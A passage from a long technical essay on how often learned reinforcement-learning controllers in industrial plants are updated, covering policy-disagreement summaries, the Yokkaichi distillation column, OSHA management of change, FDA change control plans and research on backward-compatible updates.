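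Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a program that automatically finds disagreements between two policies. It runs one policy in a simulator and computes at every step what the other would do. When the two choose different actions, the second policy takes over for a few steps. The program records where that leads, returns to the point of disagreement, and continues with the first policy. After ten simulated episodes, it swaps the roles, because the policy being run determines which situations arise. This usually finds far too many disagreements for a person to watch, so the program ranks them and shows the top five as short video clips with both policies on screen.

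The ranking uses the states that the two policies have reached by the end of the separate stretch:

importance = |V(end state under policy 1) − V(end state under policy 2)|

V adds the two policies' estimates of how good a state is, after rescaling them to be comparable. A disagreement ranks high if one policy reaches a state where both estimates are high and the other reaches a state where both are low. If one policy's car overtakes on the left and the other's on the right, and both end up in the same place, the disagreement's importance is close to zero.

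Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 online workers, who watched pairs of policies play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and chose the better player. The best policy averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. Some workers saw the disagreement clips, while others saw clips from an older method, HIGHLIGHTS, which picks each policy's most consequential moments separately. The disagreement clips led to significantly more correct choices for all three pairs. Some workers who saw the older clips thought the best policy was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog leaping between logs.

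In a second study, 45 workers watched simulated highway driving and judged which of two policies showed more of a given trait. This is closer to what an operator needs to know. Workers did significantly better with the disagreement clips for one pair of policies, but mostly because the older clips of one policy happened to show it only in the bottom lane. They did worse with the disagreement clips on one question about the other pair, though not significantly. Neither study found a significant difference in the workers' confidence or satisfaction.

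*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same kind of data to explain how two policies' preferences differ. This could help when developers have changed the reward. Routine retraining on another day's data doesn't change the reward, so there may be little difference in preferences to explain.

The ranking would need to change before a plant could use it. The two invented policies described earlier set condenser water to 70°F and 76°F, and both used 360 kW. If the end states have about the same value, the program would rank this disagreement near the bottom, although an operator would want to know about it. A ranking based on how much the setpoints change and how often the conditions occur would suit operators better. The program also counts any difference in actions as a disagreement, so it would need a tolerance for continuous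 setpoints, such as the five points that Ali and colleagues use.

It also needs a simulator, because a plant can't return to an earlier state to try the other policy. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator. Chervonyi and colleagues later built a model of a large cooling facility whose equations followed the trends in measured chiller power, but to match the measurements precisely, the coefficients had to be fitted to the equipment. Someone would have to refit the coefficients as the equipment fouled or sensors drifted.

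A larger gap in the user studies is that the workers had no experience with either policy, whereas an operator has to unlearn some of what they know about the old controller. A better test would let people work with one controller until they could predict its behavior, then replace it, show half of them a summary, and compare how well the two groups predicted the new one.

### Objections to relying on adaptation

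Bansal and colleagues, who introduced the idea of compatible updates, doubt that helping people adapt is enough. In a short companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), they argue that experts can't keep spending time relearning a system that developers may update often. An update can also change a model's answers arbitrarily, which leaves people a lot to relearn. Someone also has to prepare a course or a summary of the changes, and Bansal and colleagues say it is often impossible to do this in a form that people can interpret.

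Ten minutes of reading at the start of each of 250 shifts takes an operator about 40 hours a year, which looks manageable for a plant. The operator's lost experience with the controller is harder to make up. If a fault occurs once a year and the controller retrains daily, there will be about 365 versions between one occurrence and the next, so an operator will never see the same version handle the fault twice. Even with retraining every six weeks, there will be eight or nine. A summary drawn from ordinary operation would not cover the fault, so developers would have to simulate faults and show how the new version responds.

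Whether people can understand a summary depends on the kind of change. "Condenser water now runs about 4°F warmer on humid afternoons" is easy to remember. But the cooling controller had 12 settings, so averaging each one across five bands of outdoor temperature and five of load would give 300 averages to compare every morning. If retraining mainly changed the controller's choices between options it rated almost equally, many of those averages could shift slightly with no pattern to describe. Bansal and colleagues don't test their claim that useful summaries are often impossible, and the Frogger study suggests that a few well-chosen examples can help. But participants in that study picked the better of two players, which takes much less knowledge than predicting what a controller will do next.

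Operators could also check a display of the controller's confidence, which would not require them to remember how the previous version behaved. The cooling controller already computed a suitable measure, the disagreement among its ten networks. Bansal and colleagues consider this approach but warn that classifiers' confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. Ten networks trained on the same data can also agree on the same mistake, particularly just after a sensor has changed.

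Bansal and colleagues see helping people adapt as a complement to compatible updates, because smaller changes need less explanation.

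## The case for changing the controller rarely and under formal review

Replacing the controller less often also reduces how much operators have to relearn. If a policy stays in service for four years, what operators learned about it in the first year is still useful in the fourth, and so are the handover notes, procedures and simulator exercises based on that experience.

Keeping the policy fixed matters most for rare events. Suppose a fault occurs about once a year and four crews share the shifts. In four years the fault would occur about four times, but the average crew would see it only once. Most of what a crew knows about the controller's response would have to come from other crews' records, and those records are a reliable guide only if the same policy is still running.

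A fixed policy also makes the plant easier to diagnose. If a valve opens further than it did last month on the same readings, an operator can look for the cause in the equipment or the sensors, without also having to consider whether retraining changed the controller.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The closest published example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the learned controller. The public accounts come from the two companies, staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, or conference coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, so they probably leave out some of what went wrong.

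The column separates substances with similar boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid inside the column near a target level while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not worked, partly because weather and feedstock kept changing.

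The project began in August 2020. According to Yokogawa (2022), the software learned a policy on a simulator, and engineers then checked the policy against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They also checked it against live data and asked, among other things, whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If engineers found the policy's behavior hard to explain, they went back to training.

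For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one recommendation every 15 minutes around the clock, they would have had about 17,500 chances to compare the policy's choices with their own.

The policy then ran the valves directly for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators still phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of recommendations may not have prepared them for this, because they could reject the strange ones and so rarely saw where a series of them would lead.

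Staff say that operators later became comfortable with the controller and that people can learn new techniques by watching it. During its first year, it handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and a manager at ENEOS Materials reported no problems related to the model.

This fits the case for a stable controller but is weak evidence for it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the operators can predict what the valves will do, and people may grow comfortable with a controller simply because it works. A controller with two valves is also much easier to get to know than Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, which has 12 settings.

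### Whether the Yokkaichi policy ever changed

The accounts differ on whether the policy stayed the same. A joint release from the two companies (Yokogawa, 2023) lists as a benefit that the "same AI control model" could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the model resumed after a shutdown without retraining. But Yokogawa's customer story describes a "new version" with higher stability that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Yokogawa had modified the model using information about its behavior in the plant.

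The accounts are compatible if the original model could have kept running and the engineers chose to improve it anyway. The customer story is the most specific account, so the engineers most likely updated the model at least once, in April 2022. It is unclear whether they retrained it or modified it in some other way. The new version started less than ten weeks after the test ended, so a version based on the test results can hardly have gone through another six months of people entering its recommendations by hand.

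When the staff gave their interviews, they were building another model and planned to go back to the existing one if the new one didn't work. None of the accounts reports whether the new model entered service, and the 2026 coverage doesn't mention retraining. The Yokkaichi controller is therefore evidence that a plant can run a learned policy for years with few updates, though the policy may have changed during the four years.

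### Management of change

Process plants call their formal review of alterations "management of change". In the US, paragraph (l) of the federal safety rule 29 CFR 1910.119 requires it (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). The rule covers processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. Butadiene is a flammable gas, so the rule would cover an American column like the one at Yokkaichi if it were large enough. It also covers some cooling plants. OSHA (2006) answered questions about the rule from a consultant whose clients mostly ran ammonia refrigeration for food production.

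The employer must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to facilities that affect the process. Before any change, those procedures have to address:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- modifications to the operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- who has to authorize it

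The employer must also train and inform the operators and maintenance workers whose tasks the change affects before starting up the process or the affected part of it. For a column that runs continuously, a maintenance shutdown is a natural time to do this. The April 2022 version at Yokkaichi was introduced after one.

Even a temporary change, such as trying a new policy at a plant for a month, would need a review first and a procedure for restoring the old policy afterward.

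A plant could correctly conclude that a retrained policy was safe, hold a training session on it, and still leave operators surprised by its behavior, because the review doesn't assess whether they can predict what the new equipment will do. But someone would at least have to work out what had changed before the new policy took over, which is more than daily retraining usually involves.

### Whether a retrained policy is a replacement in kind

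The exemption for replacements in kind covers any replacement that "satisfies the design specification". Suppose a plant retrains its controller on a year of new data. The new policy reads the same sensors, moves the same valves and stays within the same limits. It is not obvious whether the plant has to review the new policy.

The argument for an exemption starts from how plants treat hardware. SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?*, a practitioner's post, describes the usual view that a new valve is a replacement in kind if its materials and its pressure and temperature ratings match the old one's. A retrained policy with the same inputs, outputs and limits looks similar. The rule's nonmandatory appendix also lets operators act within established limits on pressure, temperature and flow without a review. Two operators might handle a rising level differently, and a new policy that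 stays within the limits arguably changes no more than that.

The same appendix contains the best argument on the other side, because it lists "computer program revisions" among the equipment changes that need managing. Retraining should count as such a revision even if it changes only the network's weights, because the weights determine what the valves do. OSHA (1996) wrote that even an insignificant modification falls under management of change unless it is a replacement in kind. The comparison with human operators is also weaker than it looks, since Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, addresses how the rule applies to changes in organization and staffing.

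I think which side is right depends on what the plant wrote in its design specification. OSHA (1992) told an engineering firm that it expected employers to include loop diagrams, flow charts and narrative descriptions of control systems in their written safety information. An engineer can describe a conventional loop almost completely this way. For a learned policy, the narrative might read "keeps the level within 5% of target by moving two valves within these ranges", and almost any competent retrained policy would satisfy it. Many retrained policies would fail a more specific narrative, such as "when the level rises, opens the waste-heat valve first and leaves the steam valve alone for ten minutes".

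This gives the plant a bad incentive to document less about how its controller behaves, because it can then replace the controller more freely. The exemption also leaves less of a record, since OSHA confirmed in its 2006 letter that an employer needs no file to prove that a change was a replacement in kind, although it must still keep information about the equipment itself. By contrast, employers must keep records of reviewed equipment changes for the life of the process. OSHA reasons that staff turn over and their successors need to know the history of the design, which seems at least as true of a learned policy as of physical equipment.

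The safer reading is that retraining counts as a change unless the specification describes the controller's behavior and the new policy still fits that description. This adds little work if updates are rare. For minor and well-understood changes, the appendix allows a checklist reviewed by an authorized person, as long as the people affected are told. With daily retraining, even a one-hour checklist would take 365 hours a year, and reviewers would probably stop reading it carefully.

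### The December 2025 guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Europe and New Zealand published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Unlike the older advice, they recommend that owners update models continuously with new plant data to improve precision and reduce false alarms and missed detections. They describe drift as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data or when the production process changes.

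The agencies also list "uncertainty due to changes in automated decision-making over time" among the possible effects of unreliable AI. Continuous updating is one cause of such changes. The guidance doesn't discuss this tension or suggest how often an owner should update the system.

The agencies mention an existing change management process only for "passive" AI, whose recommendations people can put through that process before acting on them. For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies call for caution, safety thresholds and points at which a person can step in. They also want owners to detect model changes that affect safety and performance, test models in simulation before deployment, and keep a known good state they can restore.

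The agencies never ask that operators be told how an updated model behaves. Their closest recommendations are that vendors disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, that staff learn the fundamentals of AI, and that operators take part in regular reviews of how well the AI is working. A plant could follow all of this advice and still replace a policy overnight without telling the morning shift that the valves would move differently.

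The guidance's emphasis on continuous updating makes sense for its main example, a system that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. A more accurate model is more useful for that task, and nobody has to anticipate what it will do next. I would give the advice less weight for a controller that moves valves, because people do need to anticipate its actions.

### Approving changes in advance

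A single formal review can cover multiple updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get future changes to AI software approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that updates covered by the plan then need no new application.

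FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how often. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. If a new version fails the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

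One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is fairly close to plant control. Software recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider programs into the machine. The plan allows retraining to improve the recommendations for patients with a particular condition. In one scenario, the manufacturer follows the protocol, meets the criteria and updates the labeling, so it needs no new application. In another, it makes the same kind of change but has to judge the right answer by a different standard. That departs from the protocol, so the manufacturer must apply again.

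A plant could adopt much of this through its own management-of-change procedure. Engineers would review a plan once that sets out what retraining may change and by how much. Updates within the plan would need only a short check and a notice to operators, while any other update would get a full review. The OSHA rule doesn't describe such plans, but it leaves the form of the procedures to the employer. The employer would still have to inform and train affected workers for each change.

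The FDA's advice to test each new version against both the original and the previous version would be especially useful. Suppose a plant lets each update move a typical setpoint by up to 1°F. Ten updates in the same direction could then move it by 10°F within the limit. A second limit of 3°F from the original version would block the fourth such update. This would keep the training materials accurate, while the 1°F limit would still protect operators from sudden surprises.

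The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will tell users about updates, whether users can opt out, and whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version. It asks whether the manufacturer will rerun old patient data on the new model and tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. A plant could run last month's logged conditions through the new controller and show operators where the valve positions would have been different.

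Other parts would not carry over as well. The FDA's acceptance criteria mostly concern accuracy, such as how often a monitor detects an unstable patient. Several setpoints can be equally good, so a plant would have to write its own criteria for how similar two policies need to be. The FDA also reviews the plan before the device reaches anyone. Under the OSHA rule, the employer writes and authorizes its own procedures, so a plant that wanted to update freely could set itself generous limits.

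### Drift under a fixed policy

Freezing a policy fixes how the controller responds to given readings, but the readings change as the equipment ages, so operators still see the controller's behavior change.

In an example with invented numbers, a fixed rule controls the heating valve on a distillation column. The rule opens the valve to 50% when the liquid level is on target and adds 4 percentage points for every point the level rises above it, because more heat boils off more liquid. With a clean heat exchanger, 50% is exactly enough and the level stays on target. Over a year, deposits reduce the heat delivered at any valve position by a fifth. The column now needs the valve at 62.5% (50/0.8), and the rule opens it that far only when the level is about 3.1 points too high (12.5/4). Operators see a higher level and a wider-open valve, although nobody has changed the controller. If the plant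 tolerates 5 points either side of the target, the drift has used more than half of the margin above the target.

A learned policy might correct for this if its training included fouled equipment, and the Yokkaichi controller apparently handled large changes in weather and feedstock. But the published accounts don't show whether its steam savings continued after the first year, or whether a newer policy would have saved more.

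This objection is strong on performance but weaker on familiarity. Fouling happens gradually, so operators can adjust as it develops, and they have to deal with aging equipment whatever controls it. Sudden drift is harder to handle because a recalibrated sensor can make a frozen policy wrong overnight, so a plant that updates its controller once a year needs some way to respond sooner.

The usual remedy is to decide in advance what will trigger an update. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* recommends setting triggers for revalidating a laboratory's AI, such as performance drift beyond a set threshold. The aim is to catch important changes without fully reviewing every minor update. For a plant, the triggers could include a sensor recalibration, a heat exchanger cleaning or a sustained rise in energy use.

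### The size of rare updates

Rare updates also tend to be larger. Retraining after a year has to account for a year of drift, and developers are likely to save other improvements for the same release. Staff at Yokkaichi hoped to reduce the variation in the column's level from about 5% either side of the target to about 2%, which would probably require noticeably different valve movements.

How much larger depends on where the differences between policies come from. Drift accumulates between updates, but the differences that arise by chance in training do not: a policy trained from scratch departs from its predecessor by about the same random amount whether a month has passed or a year. Suppose drift moves the best setpoint by 0.2°F a month, always in the same direction, and chance adds an independent difference with a typical size of either 3°F or 0.5°F. The typical change at each update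 is the square root of the sum of the two squares:

| Typical chance difference | Change at each monthly update | Change at each annual update |
|---|---|---|
| 3°F | 3.0°F | 3.8°F |
| 0.5°F | 0.5°F | 2.5°F |

In the first row, annual updates are clearly better for operators, because each is only about a quarter larger than a monthly one and there are a twelfth as many. In the second row, waiting a year turns a series of barely noticeable changes into a single change that operators would have to learn about.

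Plant staff can estimate both quantities before choosing a schedule. Comparing controllers trained with different random seeds, as suggested earlier, would measure the difference due to chance, and training on successive months of data would show how much drift adds to it.

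## The case for penalizing departures from the old controller

A plant can also reduce the chance differences directly by using the old controller during training. Ordinary training scores a new policy only on its return, so it doesn't favor the old policy's action over another with about the same return. Developers can add a penalty that grows as the new policy departs from the old one. Training then keeps the old response unless a different one improves the return by more than the added penalty.

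Most of the research behind this idea concerns classifiers, where each case has a right answer.

### Compatible updates

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting it on those patients and makes worse decisions.

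An update is *locally compatible* with this doctor if the new model is right on every patient for whom the doctor trusted the old model and the old model was right. Checking this requires knowing whom the doctor trusts the software on. Martinez (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, pursues this individual version. Developers with many users can aim for a *globally compatible* update instead, one that is right wherever the old model was right. Such an update is locally compatible with every possible user, but few real updates achieve it, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes:

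compatibility score = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, of whom the old model gets 950 right and the new one 980. If the old model was also wrong about the 20 patients the new one gets wrong, the score is 1. If it was right about all 20, the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. Because the score averages over all patients, a high value can hide a serious problem in one group. If the 20 errors all fall among 100 elderly patients, the doctor's most trusted predictions are now wrong a fifth of the time.

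### Three versions of the penalty

To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues train the new model to minimize

L + λD

where L is the ordinary loss, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. D equals L on cases the old model got right and zero on all others. In effect, an error counts 1 + λ times if the old model would have avoided it. Where the old model was wrong, the penalty disappears and the new model is free to correct it.

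Two other penalties train the new model to copy the old one. "Imitation" penalizes any difference between the two models' probabilities, so the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. "Strict imitation" applies the same penalty only to cases the old model got right. Both gave a worse tradeoff than the new-error penalty on all three datasets.

Strict imitation does badly, even though it copies only correct answers, because it also copies the old model's low confidence in some of them. Suppose the right answer is yes and the old model gave it a probability of 0.55. A new model that gives it 0.95 has an ordinary loss of about 0.05, and the new-error penalty is equally small. But its strict imitation penalty is about 1.38, twice what it would be if the new model had stayed at 0.55. Copying outputs is standard when a small model learns from a larger and more accurate one. In these tests,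 however, the old model was less accurate than the new one, and its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

### The simulated updates

Bansal and colleagues first measured how compatible updates are without any penalty. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using logistic regression (LR) and a neural network (NN), and averaged the results over 500 runs. The models predicted whether an offender would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a hospital patient would die. The table gives each model's ranking quality, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

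| Model and task | Old ranking quality | New ranking quality | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR, reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| LR, credit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| LR, mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| NN, reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| NN, credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| NN, mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The new model ranked cases better every time, yet it lost between a quarter and three-fifths of the old model's correct answers.

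The lowest score, 0.40, may partly reflect the choice of threshold. If the old model was right on 70% of patients and the new one was still right on only 40% of those, the new model could be right on at most 58% of patients overall (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3). A model can rank patients well and still do that badly if its threshold between yes and no is in the wrong place. The updates were also extreme, with 25 times as much data as before. Adding a month of records to a year's worth at a plant should cause a smaller change.

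Raising λ improves compatibility but sacrifices some performance. For logistic regression, the curve was fairly flat over its first half, so developers could get a noticeably more compatible update with little loss of performance. Beyond that, each further gain in compatibility reduced performance more. An open-source Microsoft library, Backward Compatibility ML, includes the loss functions that Bansal and colleagues proposed and draws diagrams of the errors two models share.

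### Negative flips

Later research mostly counts negative flips. The negative flip rate is usually the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases, which equals the old model's accuracy multiplied by one minus the compatibility score. In the hospital example with a score of 0.98, the rate is 2%. Some papers divide by the number of the old model's correct answers instead, so their percentages are higher.

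Negative flips differ from forgetting, which is the drop in a model's average accuracy on earlier data. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that forgetting equals the rate of negative flips minus the rate of positive flips, the cases that the update corrects. It gives the example of two updates with the same forgetting, one with negative flips in 1 case out of 10 and the other in 3. If forgetting is zero, the first update also corrected one case and the second corrected three, so average accuracy did not change in either. In the paper's malware detectors, up to 3–6% of malicious apps were caught by an old version but missed by a new one. A penalty that kept the new model's outputs close to the old one's, with extra weight on cases the old one got right, cut this rate by up to half.

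*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) shows a similar cancellation. It compares ways of teaching a model that answers questions about images to decline unanswerable ones. With one method, the model lost 62 correct answers and gained 41, so its accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions fell by only 0.37 percentage points.

Zhang's own method sets a budget instead of a penalty. It declines as many unanswerable questions as it can while losing no more than a chosen share of correct answers on a separate calibration set. The model correctly declined 54.6% of unanswerable questions at the start. Adjusting a single threshold gave these results:

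| Correct answers lost | Unanswerable questions correctly declined |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.9% |
| 8 | 74.1% |
| 298 | 92.2% |

Losing the first eight answers gained 12 percentage points, and losing the next 290 gained another 18. Bansal and colleagues found the same general pattern. A budget would also suit a plant's management-of-change procedure better than λ, because reviewers can judge whether losing eight good responses is tolerable, but a value of λ means little to them.

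One of the strongest recent methods for reducing flips increases some of the model's margins. A margin is the gap between a classifier's score for the right category and its highest score for any other, and a small margin is easy for an update to reverse. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), the old model knew half the categories in an image collection and the new one had to learn them all. During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, so the right score for an image from an old category has to exceed them by that much more than usual. Developers remove the bonus after training, and the extra margin remains.

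The bonus alone makes the model worse at the new categories, so Ricci and colleagues also train the model to match the outputs of two others, the old model and a new one trained in the ordinary way. On the CIFAR100 dataset, negative flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3%, while the overall error rate hardly changed (39.1% to 38.6%). On the larger ImageNet1k, negative flips fell from 9.2% to 6.1%, again with almost the same error rate, compared with 7.7% using the bonus alone and 8.1% using matching alone. The method requires training an extra model and tuning the bonus for each dataset.

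Copying the old model helped here, although it had done badly for Bansal and colleagues. This is probably because the old model was now the more accurate one. On CIFAR100, its error rate on its own categories was 33.3%, compared with 40.4% for an ordinary new model with twice as many categories. An old controller is therefore worth copying only where there is reason to think it still performs well.

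An alternative to the penalty would be to predict which cases will flip and send those to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested such predictions on language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, using five updates between successive versions and a sixth with a much bigger jump in ability. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, measures of the difference between the two versions' probabilities helped more often, but not for every update.

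On multiple-choice questions, confidence worked much better among questions the old model had answered correctly, which a plant or company often can't identify in advance. Given one flipped and one unflipped question from that group, low confidence picked out the flipped one 82–85% of the time on one test. Over all questions, the rate was only 59–63%, where guessing would give 50%. Some signals held up better on other tasks. For one update, the success rate of a measure of how far the versions' probabilities had moved apart fell only from 80% to 76% on a programming test when all problems were included. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Of three examples they discuss, one showed a clear net gain of 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

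### From right answers to acceptable actions

A controller has no set of labeled correct actions, so the penalty needs another way to judge when the old response was good. Bansal and colleagues' formal definition allows this because it requires only that an action be appropriate, and several actions can be. The version below extends their idea to plants by reasoning alone, and nobody has tested it in this form.

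An action is acceptable in a given state if it respects every limit and its expected cost is within a tolerance ε of the lowest for any permissible action. In the earlier humid-afternoon example, condenser-water setpoints of 70°F and 76°F both used 360 kW. If that is the minimum and the tolerance is 1%, any permissible setpoint that uses up to 363.6 kW is acceptable, including both of these.

This shows why the classifier penalty is not enough. A new policy that moved from 70°F to 76°F would replace one acceptable action with another, and its compatibility score would be perfect, although operators would hear the tower fans drop to half their power. The penalty also has to measure distance from the old action. Training could maximize

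return − λ × average over states of w(s) × g(s) × d(new action, old action)

Here g(s) is 1 if the old action is acceptable in state s and 0 otherwise, and w(s) is the state's weight. The distance d could be the change in setpoint divided by the smallest change operators would notice, then squared.

The best argument for such a penalty is that it prevents needless switches between nearly tied setpoints. In the earlier calculation, two training runs chose between setpoints whose true costs differed by 1 kW, and estimation errors made the runs disagree 46% of the time. If leaving the old setpoint carried a penalty equivalent to 5 kW, the new run would switch only when it estimated a saving of more than 5 kW. With the same errors, it would disagree with the old run about 4% of the time. The plant would lose nothing, because estimation errors cause most of the switches that the penalty prevents.

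The penalty does make the plant miss some real but small savings. If drift has made the old setpoint 10 kW worse than the alternative, the new run still switches about 96% of the time, but if the difference is 3 kW, it switches only about 24% of the time. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much extra power use to accept in order to keep the controller's response familiar.

The weights matter most for rare events. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year. A two-hour fault accounts for 24 of them, or about 0.02%, so a penalty averaged over the year's records would barely change even if the new controller responded to the fault completely differently. Developers would have to give such states a much larger weight, and probably simulate more of them. They could give little weight to states that the old policy never reached, since operators have no expectations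 about how the controller behaves there.

### Preserving old mistakes

A penalty for departing from the old controller can preserve its errors, so g(s) switches the penalty off when the old action is no longer acceptable. For example, Luo and colleagues' cooling controller had learned to choose 47°F to offset a sensor error. If a technician corrected the sensor, that setpoint would no longer be acceptable, and g(s) should switch the penalty off so that the new policy could choose 45°F.

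This works only if the test of acceptability uses up-to-date information. A cost model trained mostly on records from before the recalibration could still rate 47°F as acceptable, and the penalty would discourage the new controller from correcting the mistake. The tolerance must also exceed the typical error in the estimated costs. Otherwise noise would turn the penalty on and off from one update to the next, bringing back some of the random variation it was meant to remove.

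An all-or-nothing switch can also cause abrupt changes. As a plant ages, the cost of the old action rises toward the tolerance limit while the penalty holds the policy in place. Once the cost exceeds that limit, the penalty disappears and the setpoint could jump several degrees in one update. Reducing the penalty gradually would spread the change over several updates. A jump may still be better for a safety limit, provided that someone tells the operators.

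### Limits on change in control policies

Some recent control methods limit how far an update can go. Of these, the hotel controller that Ali and colleagues describe is the closest to a plant. It applies a nightly penalty for moving away from the deployed version, but its rules for going live concern performance. A version can take control of the valves after at least five hours in shadow if its predicted violation rate is below 0.40, or if an operator promotes it, and the software removes it if the measured rate reaches 0.60. A version could meet these conditions and still behave unlike the last one, so only the penalty keeps its behavior familiar.

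Fine-tuning, which continues training from the old weights, is a way to stay close to the old controller with less computation. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) considers a learned controller with a filter that blocks unsafe actions. It compares two ways of updating the controller after the controlled system changes, fine-tuning for 200,000 steps at half the usual learning rate and retraining from scratch for 2 million steps. Fewer and smaller steps should change the controller less, but this isn't guaranteed. At the churn rates Schaul and colleagues measured in games, a few steps could alter many preferred actions.

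A penalty also can't guarantee consistent behavior, since a large enough reward can outweigh it. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) compares a penalty with a hard limit. The hard-limit method starts from a list of the safe actions in each state, much like the acceptable actions above. It then calculates a range for every weight in the old network, so that any network whose weights are all within their ranges chooses a safe action in every listed state. After each training step, it moves any weight outside its range back to the edge.

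They tested this on small grid worlds, including one where an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it. After learning a new layout, each policy went back to the old one:

| Update method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Fully safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Hard limit | 100% | 100% |

All three solved the new layout every time, so the hard limit did not hurt performance there, although it lowered performance slightly on the largest lake. The penalty applied to the network's weights rather than its actions, and a stronger penalty might have done better. Still, a controller that acted correctly in 94% of dangerous states was unsafe in 40% of episodes, because a single wrong step makes an episode unsafe.

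The method needs a finite list of states and actions, which a plant with continuous temperatures doesn't have. It also keeps the updated policy safe without keeping its behavior familiar. In another grid world, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, the updated policy stayed safe in every listed state of the old task, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, so it had clearly stopped doing what the old policy did.

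*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly limits risk, using data from a safe reference policy to decide how aggressively an untested policy may act. The user chooses the acceptable level of risk. Applications range from question answering to biomolecular engineering.

Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, come much closer to preserving behavior itself. They worked with simulated humanoid robots that perform a motion while being pushed. The original network never changes. Each update adds a short corrective skill and a rule that activates it based on the robot's observations. The rule must not activate the skill in any state recorded during earlier successes. Software then replays those successes and accepts the update only if the robot moves exactly as before.

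Li and colleagues tried two updates on each of four combinations of robot and motion, and tested the results on 192 pushes that they had kept out of training. The original controllers recovered from 60 of them, and the updated ones recovered from 122, including all of those 60. They then fitted the takeover rules again without the restriction. The robots now recovered from 144 pushes, gaining 33 and losing 11 compared with the restricted version. But eight of the 83 protected motions no longer finished, and many others finished by a different route. In all, 46 protected motions had stayed identical only because of the restriction.

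This is unusually direct evidence of how much keeping old behavior limits improvement. The updates achieved 62 of the 84 additional recoveries available without the restriction, or about three-quarters. They may not keep doing this well, since every update adds protected motions and leaves less room for the next. On one robot and motion, two repetitions of the whole procedure each stalled after a single update. A plant also can't replay an afternoon exactly, because the weather and load won't repeat. It could check that a new policy chooses the same actions in logged states, which is a weaker test but needs no simulator.

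### Accumulated change

Small changes in the same direction can add up under a penalty, as they can under the per-update limits discussed earlier. Twelve monthly updates that each raise a setpoint by 0.3°C add up to 3.6°C, or about 6.5°F. Twelve steps of the same size in random directions would typically add up to only about 1°C, so steady drift in the plant is the greater concern. The changes add up faster with nightly retraining. If Ali and colleagues' controller opened a valve 0.1 percentage points further every night, the valve would be 36 points further open after a year.

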